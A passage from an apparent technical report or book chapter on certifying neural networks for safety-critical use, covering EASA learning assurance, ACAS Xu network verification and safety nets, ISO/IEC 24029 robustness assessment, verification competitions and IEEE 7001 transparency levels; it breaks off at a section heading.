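EASA's approach is learning assurance, a set of planned activities meant to give adequate confidence that developers have found and corrected the errors in a learning process. Engineers often draw conventional development as a V that runs down from requirements to code and back up through the tests. EASA adds a second V for data, training and checks on the model, which makes a W. The table lists the main subjects, based on the account by Bezzecchi and colleagues. The examples are invented and concern a camera that helps pilots land by estimating the aircraft's position relative to the runway.

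| Subject | What developers have to provide | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Operational design domain | The conditions in which the system has to work | Daylight approaches to paved runways with visibility above 5 km |
| Data | Requirements for completeness, accuracy and labels, and checks against them | Pictures from every season, with the aircraft's true position labelled to within 1 m |
| Training | A record of how each version came about, from raw data to final weights | The list of pictures, settings and software behind version 3.2 |
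| Generalisation | A numerical limit on how much worse the model does on new inputs | At most 1 percentage point more errors than on the training pictures |
| Robustness | Evidence of stable results under small changes and in unusual conditions | The estimate moves by less than 2 m when there is a raindrop on the lens |
| Implementation | Evidence that the model behaves the same on the aircraft's computer as it did in training | Identical results for the test pictures on both machines |

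Most of these are process requirements. The generalisation and robustness rows are performance requirements, but the developer proposes the measures and thresholds.

The limit on generalisation is the hardest to supply. Statistical learning theory offers a formula for calculating one from the training data. Suppose training could have produced any of *M* different networks, and the developers used *n* independent examples. Then, with 95 per cent confidence,

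error on new inputs ≤ error on training examples + √((ln *M* + ln 20) / 2*n*).

A small network with 13,305 weights of 32 bits each has *M* = 2^(32 × 13,305), so ln *M* is about 295,000. To reduce the last term to 1 percentage point, the developers need about 1.5 billion examples. For a camera network with ten million weights, they need about a trillion pictures.

Testing the finished network on fresh pictures requires far less data. There is only one network to consider, so *M* is 1 and about 15,000 pictures are enough for the same margin. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, note that EASA's latest draft guidance divides the old objective into a limit established in advance and one established on the trained model. Developers of large networks can realistically meet only the second. Both calculations assume that the examples resemble what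 the aircraft will encounter, which is why EASA puts so much emphasis on the operational design domain and the data.

EASA also has separate explainability objectives for engineers and for crew. Its definition of explainability adds to the one in ISO/IEC 22989 that the information must be reliable and come "with the appropriate level of detail and with appropriate timing". Engineers and auditors have weeks to study a heat map of the pixels that influenced a position estimate. A pilot 60 metres above the ground has a few seconds and mainly needs to know whether to trust the estimate, so a flag that reads "runway partly hidden" is more useful. Where full insight into a model isn't possible, EASA expects extra safety measures to cover the remaining risk. It also wants the system to record data for accident investigators.

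EASA does not currently accept machine learning at levels A or B. A network has to meet the full level assigned to it, so a manufacturer can't avoid this restriction by arguing that the network is only a small part of a larger system.

### The rules in late 2026

EASA has set out learning assurance in a series of concept papers, which are guidance, not law. Manufacturers who apply early agree special conditions with EASA based on these papers. As a first step towards general rules, EASA published a draft, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, on 10 November 2025 (EASA (2026)). It contains specifications for trustworthy AI that correspond to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not published its responses by September (Ryan (2026), *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*). A second proposal will apply the general specifications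 to particular fields of aviation.

NPA 2025-07 covers systems that assist people or work alongside them. According to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*, it includes supervised learning (learning from labelled examples) and unsupervised learning (finding patterns without labels). Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error), knowledge-based systems and generative AI are deferred. EASA's draft concept paper of June 2026 explores reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and operations with no person present. Comments on that draft closed on 12 August (EASA (2026)).

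The joint industry standard is narrower. A committee of SAE International and EUROCAE has worked since 2019 on a text that SAE calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324. The committee's slides, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), limit the first issue to supervised learning that ends before delivery, and to level C and below. They also exclude information security and human factors, so makers will need other guidance on what to show the crew. The first SAE ballot produced about 1,800 comments, and the committee then aimed to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* now gives a target of 31 December 2026 and still lists the text as a draft. It also gives June 2027 as the target for a companion report on reinforcement learning.

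The committee, EASA and the FAA all exclude models that keep learning in service, at least for first approvals. An approval applies to one fixed version, and an aircraft whose model adjusted its weights in flight would soon be running a version nobody had tested. Two aircraft of the same type would also end up running different versions. The exclusion would also rule out NASA's adaptive F-15 controller, Ladkin's example.

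The FAA is also concerned that ARP6983 concentrates on the development process at the expense of evidence about the finished model, Bezzecchi and colleagues report. It wants applicants to set requirements for the model's properties, such as its expected error and its sensitivity to small changes in the input, and then show that the installed system meets them. This concern is reasonable, but showing that a system meets a requirement that allows very few errors brings back the problem of test size.

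The FAA has begun with individual projects. In one, the FAA and Collins Aerospace, where Cofer works, agreed on a method of compliance for a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes. The network is at level D and the pilot can ignore its advice, so the project was a low-stakes way to find out what evidence an authority needs. It is much less informative about a network whose advice a crew has to follow at once.

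### A table too large for the aircraft

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system of that more demanding kind. It issues turning advice to an uncrewed aircraft when another aircraft, the intruder, comes too close. Its designers used an optimisation method, rather than training on examples, to calculate the expected penalty for each possible piece of advice in a very large number of situations. They stored the results in a lookup table. In flight, the system looks up the current situation and selects the advice with the lowest expected penalty.

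Seven values describe a situation: the distance to the intruder, its direction, its heading, the speeds of the two aircraft, the time until they lose safe vertical separation, and the previous advice. The five possible pieces of advice are "clear of conflict", which means no turn is needed, and a weak (1.5 degrees per second) or strong (3 degrees per second) turn to the left or right.

The table grows quickly because each added variable multiplies the number of entries. In *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026) describe a version with five tables, one for each previous piece of advice. Each table covers 41 distances, 39 directions, 39 headings, 12 speeds for each aircraft and 10 time values, or nearly 90 million situations. That takes 944 MB, while recent flight management computers have about 512 MB of memory.

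Researchers therefore trained 45 neural networks to imitate the table, one for each combination of nine time values and five possible previous advisories. Each network takes the other five values as inputs and has a total of 300 units across six hidden layers. It has 13,305 weights, the number used in the calculation above, and takes up about 53 kB. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) reports that the networks replaced a table of more than 2 GB and together take up less than 3 MB.

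### What Katz and colleagues proved

Earlier certification work on the system included 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues considered this insufficient for the networks, which also give advice in every situation between those tested. Their program, Reluplex, searches for an input that violates a stated property. If it rules out every input, it has proved that the property holds. They tried it on ten properties. In the table, a lower score is better because the system picks the advice with the lowest score.

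| Property | Networks tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit. | 45 | Proved for 41, ran out of time on 4 |
| 2. In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score. | 36 | Proved for 1, refuted for 35 |
| 3 and 4. In certain situations with the intruder directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict". | 42 each | Proved for all |
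| 5. If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right". | 1 | Proved |
| 7. If the aircraft are far apart in height, the advice is never a strong turn. | 1 | Ran out of time |
| 8. If they are far apart in height and the last advice was "weak left", the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict". | 1 | Refuted |
| 6, 9 and 10. The advice is consistent in three other regions. | 1 each | Proved |

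Properties 2 and 8 were refuted for different reasons. Katz and colleagues decided that the 35 failures of property 2 were acceptable, because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice even when the intruder is far away. The error was therefore in the property rather than the networks. The failure of property 8 was a real disagreement with the lookup table, and they planned to correct it by retraining the network. Someone would then have to rerun the other proofs for that network, and property 6 alone took 50 hours on one network.

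These proofs cover every input in a region, which no number of simulated encounters can do. However, Reluplex used rounded arithmetic, and its developers could limit the rounding errors but not guarantee that none affected a result. A larger limitation is that the ten properties do not include a guarantee that the two aircraft will miss each other. *Reluplex* covers one piece of advice at a time, while a collision depends on a sequence of them and on how the aircraft move in between. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) applied a method that works backwards from collisions through such sequences, and concluded that the compression was unsafe.

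The networks also do poorly when compared directly with the tables. Boniol and colleagues took five of the 45 networks and checked their advice in every situation in the relevant parts of the tables. The networks agreed with the table in 92 to 99 per cent of situations where it gave "clear of conflict", but in only 57 to 70 per cent of those where it called for a turn. Situations that need no turn fill most of the table, so a single average would have hidden the low agreement on turns.

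### Reverting to the table

One remedy is to keep the parts of the table that the networks may get wrong. Damour, De Grancey and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, divided the possible situations into boxes whose corners are neighbouring entries in the table. For each box, they tried to prove that the network would give only advice that the table gives at one of the corners. If the proof failed, they stored that part of the table in what they called a safety net. In flight, a small conventional program first checks whether the situation falls in a stored box. If so, the aircraft follows the table; otherwise, it follows the network.

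Unlike the monitors described earlier, which have to recognise during operation that a network is going wrong, this system relies on engineers having worked out beforehand where the network cannot be trusted. It reverts to the table wherever the proof did not succeed, even in boxes where the network might be right.

To keep the work manageable, Damour and colleagues fixed both aircraft's speeds and the time value, which left 304,000 boxes. Varying the speeds would have raised the number to about 37 million. A fast, approximate method handled most of the 304,000 in about 15 minutes, and exact solvers needed two to three days for the rest. The stored parts of the table took up only 162 kB with one network design and 39 kB with another.

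Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center published open versions of this design in August 2026, using simplified tables for horizontal and vertical avoidance. They skipped the proofs and instead ran the networks on every entry in the tables, storing each entry that the networks got wrong. The networks were right on 99.65 per cent of the horizontal entries and 97.77 per cent of the vertical ones. The complete horizontal system took up 4.76 MiB. The vertical one took up 222.83 MiB, 99 per cent of it for the entries that the networks got wrong.

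Christensen and colleagues argue that their design meets several of EASA's objectives automatically. They say there is no gap between training and use because they have checked every possible input, and that even a badly trained network would be safe because it would just need a larger stored table. However, this holds only at the entries of the original tables. In flight, their system rounds each situation to the nearest entry, while the original system interpolates between entries. Damour and colleagues' boxes also cover the space between entries, but take much longer to check.

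The memory savings are also less impressive than they look. Christensen and colleagues compare their systems with the 4 GiB that a full ACAS Xu table needs, but they compressed much smaller tables and acknowledge that a production version would be considerably larger. Their simplified horizontal and vertical tables have about 2.2 million and 36 million entries. Stored as plain lists with one byte of advice per entry, these tables would take up about 2 MiB and 35 MiB, less than the versions with neural networks, and give exactly the same answers.

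Boniol and colleagues compressed the full horizontal tables without a neural network by turning each one into a decision diagram, a chart of yes-or-no questions about the inputs in which identical branches are merged. The five diagrams total about 12 MB and give the same advice as the tables in every situation, but they omit the scores that ACAS Xu needs to choose a turn when there are several intruders. For a single intruder, a neural network would save only a few megabytes more, which seems too little reason for an authority to accept the extra evidence and complexity it involves.

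### Why a camera is harder

ACAS Xu is well suited to proof because each network has only five inputs, all within known ranges, and the tables already contain the correct answer for each entry. People can still disagree about what is correct. When Boniol and colleagues checked the ten properties on the tables, four properties failed on at least one table. For example, the tables do not always give "strong right" for a near intruder approaching from the left when the previous turn was to the right. Katz and colleagues had tested that property on only one network. A proof cannot settle whether the table or the property is wrong, so someone has to decide.

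A camera-based landing aid has neither advantage. Even a small grayscale picture of 640 by 480 pixels has 307,200 inputs, each with 256 possible values, so nobody can test the network on every possible picture. There is also no table of correct answers. Engineers know the correct position for a picture only if someone measured where the aircraft was when the camera took the picture. If they had a formula that gave the position for any picture, they would not need the network.

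Stating what to prove is just as difficult. Engineers can express "the intruder is within 2 km and on the left" as limits on two of ACAS Xu's inputs, but they cannot express "the picture shows a wet runway at dusk" as limits on pixel values, because the same pixel may be bright in one such picture and dark in the next. They can prove that slightly brightening one particular picture will not move the estimated position by more than a metre, but that proof does not cover a picture of another runway.

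Without a table, the system also has nothing exact to revert to. A designer could have it compare the camera's estimate with satellite navigation or a radio landing beam, and tell the crew to abandon the approach if the two disagree. This check works best at airports that already have good landing equipment, where the camera is least needed.

The main evidence for the camera therefore has to come from tests. Successive pictures are so alike that 15,000 pictures from 30 approaches are closer to 30 independent tests than to 15,000. To show with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than one approach in 100,000 produces a dangerous estimate, the maker needs about 300,000 independent approaches with no dangerous estimates, spread across the runways, seasons and weather that the system is supposed to handle.

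## ISO/IEC 24029 and the measurement of robustness in neural networks

ISO/IEC 24029 is a series of documents on how to assess whether a neural network still works when its inputs change. It covers both proofs and tests, and it applies to every industry, so it is not tailored to specific uses such as aviation. A developer who follows it can report precisely what a network withstood, but the developer decides which disturbances to try and how good the result has to be.

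### Statistical, formal and empirical methods

Part 1, ISO/IEC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2021), is a technical report that divides the methods for measuring robustness into three groups. Statistical methods measure performance on a set of test data, and anyone with the same data can repeat the measurement. Formal methods produce proofs, such as those for the ACAS Xu networks. Empirical methods, such as field trials, rely on observation and expert judgement, so a second team may not get the same result.

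A statistical test of the network that detects people near a robot arm could count how many people the network misses in 10,000 blurred photographs. A formal method could prove that the network still detects the person in one photograph if every pixel gets up to 1 per cent brighter or darker. In an empirical trial, a safety engineer could watch the arm in a working factory for a month. ISO/IEC 24029 treats each result as a partial indicator that evaluators should combine with the others.

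ISO/IEC also point out that a robust system can be unstable. For example, a truck's neural network may steer left around a pillar in one image and right in a nearly identical one, but this change does no harm if both routes are safe.

The report sets out a workflow in which evaluators state a goal, plan and run the tests, analyse and interpret the results, and decide whether the network has met the goal. If it has not, they return to an earlier step, where they may add goals or change the metrics. Such changes are reasonable during development, but in a final check they would let a maker keep changing the metric until the network passed.

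ISO/IEC 24029 calls for evaluators to define the robustness goal well, but its example is loose. The example goal is robustness to inputs that differ from the training data but come from the same domain, and the example refers to a list of possible metrics. It does not specify how different the inputs are or how well the network must perform on them.

### What part 2 requires

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks — Part 2* (2023) is an International Standard on formal methods. Its users describe the network and a requirement in the same mathematical language, then run a tool that returns a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result.

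The binding provisions mostly concern what users must define. Users must describe the domain, the set of possible inputs, by clear attributes. For face recognition, these could include a minimum face size of 40 by 40 pixels and a limit on how much of the face may be hidden. To show that an output stays the same, users must define the range of inputs, the range of outputs and the property they expect. To show that it varies only a little, they must state the domain and the thresholds.

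Part 2 covers two further properties. Relevance concerns which inputs influence an answer most, for example whether a network identifies a vehicle by its wheels. ISO/IEC accept that experts may disagree about this and suggest a vote. Reachability concerns whether a machine the network controls can ever reach a given state, such as a collision. It covers whole sequences of decisions, which the ten ACAS Xu properties did not.

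Anyone who compares the robustness of two networks must use the same task, domain and objective for both. A supplier therefore cannot claim that its network is more robust than a rival's if it tested its own on faint noise and the rival's on heavy noise.

An assessor can check all of this, but ISO/IEC set no minimum for how much a maker must prove. A maker could prove that a detector's answer for a single photograph stays the same under a change of one brightness level in 255, document the proof correctly, and conform. The buyer would have to read the documents to learn how limited the proof was.

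### The draft of part 3

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks — Part 3* (2025) covers statistical methods and is still a draft. Its ISO/IEC catalogue entry showed that voting had closed by June 2026 and listed no later stage.

The draft sets stricter requirements for the process than part 2 does. Makers must identify the disturbances they expect, test each one separately where possible, and test meaningful combinations, such as rain at night. They must collect fresh data during use and repeat the assessment at intervals that depend on the risk. When they move the network to different hardware, they must check the effect of any change in its arithmetic.

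ISO/IEC distinguish unusual inputs within the intended domain from inputs outside it. For a system that recognises German as spoken in Germany, background noise is within the domain and Austrian German is outside it. Users can learn from a test on Austrian speakers what to expect in Austria, but the test does not make the system suitable for use there.

The simplest measure is the drop in performance between normal and disturbed conditions. The network "shall be considered robust" if the drop is smaller than a threshold that the maker has set and justified in advance. This test can favour a weak network. Suppose one network's accuracy falls from 95 to 90 per cent in fog and another's from 70 to 68. With a threshold of three percentage points, only the second passes, although the first is much more accurate in both conditions. A committee could prevent this by also requiring a minimum accuracy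 in fog.

A maker who sets no threshold at the start must set one during development, taking a baseline measurement into account. The maker can therefore see how the network performs and then choose a threshold it will meet. The draft requires a written justification, so a good assessor could object, but the draft contains no figure the assessor could cite.

### Local robustness worked by hand

Most formal work on neural networks concerns local robustness. A network is locally robust at an input *x* if it gives the same class for every input within a distance *ε* of *x*. For images, the distance is usually the largest change in any single pixel value, so every pixel may change by up to *ε* at once. Global robustness would cover every input in the domain, but ISO/IEC note that it is harder to specify.

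A very small network shows how such a proof works and how it can fail. It has two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, and two hidden units:

*h*₁ = ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂) and *h*₂ = ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂),

where ReLU replaces a negative number with zero. The score is *h*₂ − 2*h*₁, and the network answers "person" if the score is positive. For the input (1, 0.5), the hidden units are 0.5 and 1.5, so the score is 0.5 and the answer is "person".

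Now let each input change by up to *ε* = 0.1, so that *x*₁ lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and *x*₂ between 0.4 and 0.6. The cheapest method, interval bounds, carries only the lowest and highest possible values from one layer to the next:

| Quantity | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| *h*₁ | 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 | 1.1 − 0.4 = 0.7 |
| *h*₂ | 0.9 + 0.4 = 1.3 | 1.1 + 0.6 = 1.7 |
| Score | 1.3 − 2 × 0.7 = −0.1 | 1.7 − 2 × 0.3 = 1.1 |

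The interval [−0.1, 1.1] includes negative scores, so the method cannot certify the answer. But a score of −0.1 is impossible because it combines the lowest *h*₂, which occurs only at *x*₁ = 0.9, with the highest *h*₁, which occurs only at *x*₁ = 1.1.

An exact analysis keeps track of that connection. Both hidden units stay positive throughout the range, so ReLU changes nothing and the score is

(*x*₁ + *x*₂) − 2(*x*₁ − *x*₂) = 3*x*₂ − *x*₁.

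Its minimum is 3 × 0.4 − 1.1 = 0.1. The network is robust at this input after all.

Interval bounds are sound but incomplete. The true score always lies inside the interval, so the method never certifies a network that is not robust, but it can fail to certify one that is. In this example it certifies robustness only up to *ε* ≈ 0.083, although the network is robust up to 0.125. An assessor who gets an inconclusive result therefore cannot tell whether the network lacks robustness or the bounds are too loose. A counterexample proves that the network is not robust at a given *ε*. At *ε* = 0.13, the input (1.13, 0.37) gives a score of −0.02, which changes the answer.

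A tool can often make a failed proof succeed by splitting the input range into smaller pieces. If it cuts the range of *x*₁ in half, interval bounds give minimum scores of 0.1 for the lower half and 0 for the upper half, but the proof needs a score above 0. Cutting the upper half again gives 0.1 and 0.05. All three pieces now have positive minimum scores, and together they cover every permitted input.

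In a large network, the number of pieces can become unmanageable. *Clip-and-Verify*, by Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, describes the problem as NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast on every network.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing avoids looking inside the network. The developer adds random noise to the input many times, runs the network on each noisy copy, and takes the most common answer. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation *σ*. Suppose the network gives the leading class with probability at least *p*A and every other class with probability at most *p*B. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved in 2019 that the most common answer then stays the same within a radius

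*R* = (*σ*/2)(Φ⁻¹(*p*A) − Φ⁻¹(*p*B)),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. With *σ* = 0.5, *p*A = 0.9 and *p*B = 0.1, the two terms are 1.28 and −1.28, so *R* is about 0.64.

The radius and the *ε* in the hand-worked example measure distance differently. The radius limits the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so a larger change to one pixel leaves an attacker less for the others. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.64 allows a change of 163 brightness levels in a single value. If the change is spread evenly over a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels, the same radius allows about three levels in each value. In a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, it allows less than half a level, which no one would notice.

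The guarantee applies to the vote and not to the original network, so the machine has to run the vote for every decision. A robot arm that checks ten pictures a second, with 1,000 noisy copies of each, has to run the network 10,000 times a second. The developer also has to estimate the probabilities from a sample, which leaves a small chance that the certificate is wrong. If the network classifies all 1,000 copies the same way, the radius at 99.9 per cent confidence is about 1.2. Using 100,000 copies instead increases it to about 1.9, a little over half as much again for a hundred times as many runs.

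The method works on a network of any size, as long as someone can run it. However, the network has to recognise people through heavy noise. Raising *σ* extends the radius for a given pair of probabilities, but it also makes the noisy pictures harder to classify, which lowers *p*A.

### What verification tools can handle

Researchers compare formal tools every year in the VNN-COMP competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports on seven tools and 25 sets of problems, 16 of them in the main track. Each problem has a network, a property and a time limit. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, and a wrong answer loses 150.

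The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 2,575 problems in the main track, 1,493 with proofs and 1,082 with counterexamples. NeuralSAT came second with 2,437. Zhou and colleagues note that α,β-CROWN has won every year since 2021. For each unit, it stores a formula in terms of the inputs as well as a lowest and highest value, and it splits the problem when the formulas are not precise enough. In the hand-worked example, it would find 3*x*₂ − *x*₁ and need no splitting.

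The table shows some of the networks. The last column gives the number of input values that can vary.

| Problem set | Track | Parameters | Inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying sentences (safeNLP) | Main | 4,000 | 30 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | Main | 13,000 | 5 |
| Small vision transformers | Extended | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 |
| German traffic signs | Extended | 0.9–1.7 million | 2,700–12,000 |
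| Pictures in 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | Main | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 |
| Artificial "lattice" networks | Main | 17,000–67 million | 2 |
| Photographs (VGGNet16) | Extended | 138 million | 150,000 |

The number of parameters alone is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The largest lattice networks have 67 million parameters but only two inputs, so a tool has far fewer combinations of input values to consider than with a picture. Some properties of the photograph network allow only one pixel to change. Tools have also become faster on the older problems. They now get 116 seconds to check each ACAS Xu property, though some of these checks originally took days or never finished.

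The choice of tool still makes a large difference to what can be proved. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) lists at least a dozen properties of small vision transformers that one tool proved in under 1.5 seconds and for which no other tool has a result. A maker whose tool cannot prove robustness could spend weeks retraining a network that was already robust.

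Tools can also be wrong. SobolBox samples inputs rather than covering them all, so its "no violation" verdicts are, according to its description, high-confidence but unsound. Kaulen and colleagues counted 55 SobolBox results that were wrong or lacked a required counterexample. Because rounding can make the same counterexample succeed on one computer and fail on another, they scored the competition again, accepting counterexamples that missed a violation by no more than a millionth, and SobolBox's count rose to 437. Four of the formal tools had between 2 and 20 such results, though some of these may be correct proofs with tiny margins. α,β-CROWN had none under either rule.

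The organisers' longer-term aim is to make tools produce proofs that a separate program can check, as with Claude's proofs for conventional software.

### Attacks and leaderboards

Most robustness benchmarks use attacks instead of proofs. An attack resembles training, but it changes the pixels instead of the weights, each time in the direction that raises the network's error, without going beyond *ε*. If the attack finds a picture that the network gets wrong, the network is not robust around the original picture. Failing to find one does not prove robustness, because a better attack might succeed.

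Attacks therefore overestimate the share of pictures on which a network is robust, and incomplete proofs underestimate it, so a careful report gives both figures. In one of the competition's problem sets, every property has a known violation, so a tool that reports a proof there probably has a bug. Some of the violations are hidden so that standard attacks are unlikely to find them.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks networks by how well they withstand a standard set of attacks. A 2024 network by Brian Bartoldson and colleagues, with about 366 million parameters, correctly classified 93.7 per cent of unaltered small pictures of ten kinds of object. This fell to 73.7 per cent when the attacks could change each colour value by up to 8 levels in 255. An ordinary network usually gets almost every picture wrong under the same attacks. This is an improvement, but a network that misclassifies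 about a quarter of pictures under attack is still far from meeting SIL 1.

ImageNet-C, another benchmark, tests networks on 15 kinds of image corruption, including fog, snow and blur, at five strengths each. These conditions are closer to what a truck's camera will encounter, but the results apply only to the images in the set.

### Who chooses *ε*

In the competition, the people who propose a problem choose *ε*. The group that proposed the vision transformer problem chose one brightness level in 255, and the group that proposed the traffic sign problem chose five values from 1 to 15. The vision transformer group also removed pictures on which an attack succeeded and those that a simple method could certify. This leaves the hard cases, which are useful for comparing tools. But if a maker removed the pictures on which attacks succeeded before assessing its own detector, the result would be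 worthless.

A larger *ε* is not always a better requirement. If *ε* is large enough, an attacker can change the pixels of a handwritten 3 until people read it as a 1. The network should then change its answer, but under the definition this is a failure.

The best way to set *ε* is to measure conditions where the machine will work. If flickering lamps change the brightness of a factory floor by up to 3 per cent, the detector needs to withstand a change of about 8 levels on a pixel scale of 0 to 255. ISO/IEC cannot supply that number for every factory, but a committee writing a standard for robot arms could require makers to measure it and test the detector against changes at least that large.

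Each proof is certain for its own picture, but any conclusion about other pictures is statistical and depends on the number of pictures sampled. If a network is proved robust on 100 randomly chosen pictures, the reasoning used for the robot arm's 200 trials supports only the claim, at 95 per cent confidence, that the network is robust on at least 97 per cent of similar pictures.

### Fog and new cameras

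Fog or a slight camera movement can change pixels by far more than the leaderboard's limit of 8 levels. A simple model of fog mixes the picture with white. If the mixture is 30 per cent white, a black pixel rises by 77 levels, nearly ten times the limit. A new camera that points slightly to one side may shift the picture by a single pixel, which a person would hardly notice, but at the edge between a dark coat and a white wall, that shift can change a value by almost the full 255 levels.

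Raising *ε* to 77 would also permit every other change of that size, including ones that erase the person, so it makes more sense to describe the fog itself. If *t* is the share of white in the picture, the developer can use a tool to try to prove that the network's answer stays the same for every *t* from 0 to 0.3. Only one number varies, so this can be easier to prove than robustness to small changes in thousands of pixels. But real fog thickens with distance, and the proof does not cover fog that behaves differently from the formula.

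Researchers have tried this with camera movements in one of the competition's problem sets. A tool has to prove that a network still recognises an object in a room when the camera shifts by up to about 0.01 millimetres or turns by up to about 0.00025 degrees. These limits are so small that a vibrating robot arm would exceed both.

Another set uses a learned model to generate slanted versions of handwritten digits, and the tool has to prove that a classifier reads all of them correctly. A learned model can produce more natural distortions than a formula can, but someone has to show that it produces the distortions that occur in practice, which is difficult for the same reasons as with any other network.

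A change of surroundings can lower a network's accuracy. The most accurate of the traffic sign networks recognised 96 per cent of German signs in tests, but 88 per cent of Belgian signs and 82 per cent of Chinese signs of the same types. A Belgian buyer could not have predicted this drop from a certificate covering changes of a few brightness levels on German signs.

Training a network to withstand small changes in pictures can make it less accurate in fog. Dong Yin and colleagues reported in 2019 that such training lowered accuracy on foggy pictures from about 86 to 55 per cent, although it helped with several kinds of noise. A maker could therefore improve its score on one robustness test and sell a detector that misses more people in fog.

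### The cost in accuracy

Training for robustness also tends to reduce accuracy on ordinary pictures. Bartoldson's network classified about 94 per cent of unchanged pictures correctly, while the best networks trained without attacks get about 99 per cent or more right. The two vision transformers in the competition got only 60 and 62 per cent right on unchanged pictures of the same kind, partly because the researchers had to shrink them to make it feasible for the tools to analyse them.

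Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often disturbances occur. Suppose an ordinary detector misses 1 person in 1,000 in normal conditions and 100 in 1,000 in disturbed ones, while a robust detector misses 5 and 10 respectively. The robust detector misses fewer people overall only if more than about 4 per cent of encounters are in disturbed conditions. In a clean, well-lit factory, the ordinary detector may be safer. If someone is trying to mislead the detector, the past frequency of disturbances is no guide, because the attacker chooses when to act.

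### Why text needs a different definition

Local robustness is defined using a distance between inputs, and there is no obvious way to measure distance between texts. Adding "don't" to "take two tablets" reverses the advice with one word, while a good paraphrase may change every word and keep the meaning. ISO/IEC's draft of part 3 instead suggests testing particular kinds of change. Evaluators can swap neighbouring letters to imitate typing errors, or add a random web address to a message, and check that the output stays the same.

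Formal tools need numbers, so in the safeNLP problems a language model called Sentence-BERT first turns each sentence into a list of numbers. A small network then uses 30 numbers to classify the sentence, for example as a question about whether the user is talking to a machine. The researchers wrote variations of each sentence, with typing errors and new wording, and drew the smallest box containing all the resulting numbers. The tools then tried to prove that the small network gives every point in the box the same class.

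A successful proof covers infinitely many points, but many of them correspond to no sentence. The box may also leave out new paraphrases and include sentences with a different meaning. The proof covers only the small network, with about 4,000 parameters, and not the far larger model that produced the numbers. Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, are hard to verify directly, mainly, according to ISO/IEC, because of the layers that relate the parts of a text to one another.

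Chatbots pose a further difficulty because their output is also text. An assessor can easily see whether a classifier has changed its answer from "person" to "no person". A chatbot can give the same advice in different words, or drop one word and give the opposite advice, so someone has to decide when two answers count as the same before anyone can measure how stable the chatbot's answers are.

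## IEEE 7001, ISO/IEC TS 6254 and the requirement to explain

A developer can measure a network's robustness without knowing how it reaches its answers, but people who investigate a robot's accidents, or whose loan application a computer rejects, often want to know how the system reached its decision. IEEE took up this problem early, in *Ethically Aligned Design*, a book of advice on autonomous systems. The first version came out in December 2016, the same year IEEE launched the project behind it, according to Robohub's *Ethically Aligned Design* (2016).

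In that version, IEEE advised software engineers to use black-box components "only with extraordinary caution and ethical care", because ordinary methods cannot fully inspect, validate or justify the results. IEEE left that sentence out of the First Edition of 2019, but made its advice on reducing the risks slightly firmer by removing the qualifier "where possible". Both versions recommend keeping a trace of the computation, like an aircraft's flight recorder, so that people can find out afterwards what led to a dangerous action. Neither version is a standard, and an assessor could not test whether engineers had used "extraordinary caution".

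### Five groups and five levels

IEEE 7001 replaced this general advice with features that an assessor can look for. IEEE approved it in December 2021 and published it in March 2022 as the *IEEE Standard for Transparency of Autonomous Systems* (Winfield, Watson and colleagues, 2022). *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021), a paper by members of the working group, had already described the draft. The paper defines transparency as the transfer of honest information about the causes of a system's behaviour, in a form the recipient can understand. It defines explainability as the part of transparency that non-experts can use. ISO/IEC 22989, by contrast, treats the two as separate properties.

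The draft has a scale from 0 to 5 for each of five groups: users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. For each level, the assessor only has to check whether a feature is present. Level 1 covers what a well-designed robot would already have had in 2021, and some higher levels depended on research still in progress at the time. The table shows the levels for two of the groups.

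| Level | Users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A manual describes how the robot behaves in different circumstances. | A recorder captures the robot's surroundings before and during an accident. |
| 2 | An interactive simulation presents this information. | A log records sensor inputs, commands and movements, with times. |
| 3 | The robot can answer "why did you just do that?" | The log follows an open or industry standard and includes high-level decisions. |
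| 4 | The robot can answer "what would you do if …?" | The log includes the reasons for those decisions. |
| 5 | Not defined | Investigators also get tools for visualising the log. |

A robot reaches a given level for investigators only if it also meets all the lower ones. The Cruise car recorded a side impact as its reason for pulling over, which is the kind of information level 4 calls for. But if Cruise kept the data in a proprietary format, the car would score only 2.

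The two questions for users differ in how easily an assessor can check the answers. If a care robot states that it would call for help when someone falls, the assessor can lie on the floor and see whether it does. When the robot explains why it has just stopped, the assessor cannot test the explanation this way and needs other evidence that the stated reason is the real one. The draft requires honest information but does not specify how to check it.

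### Scoring a robot teddy bear

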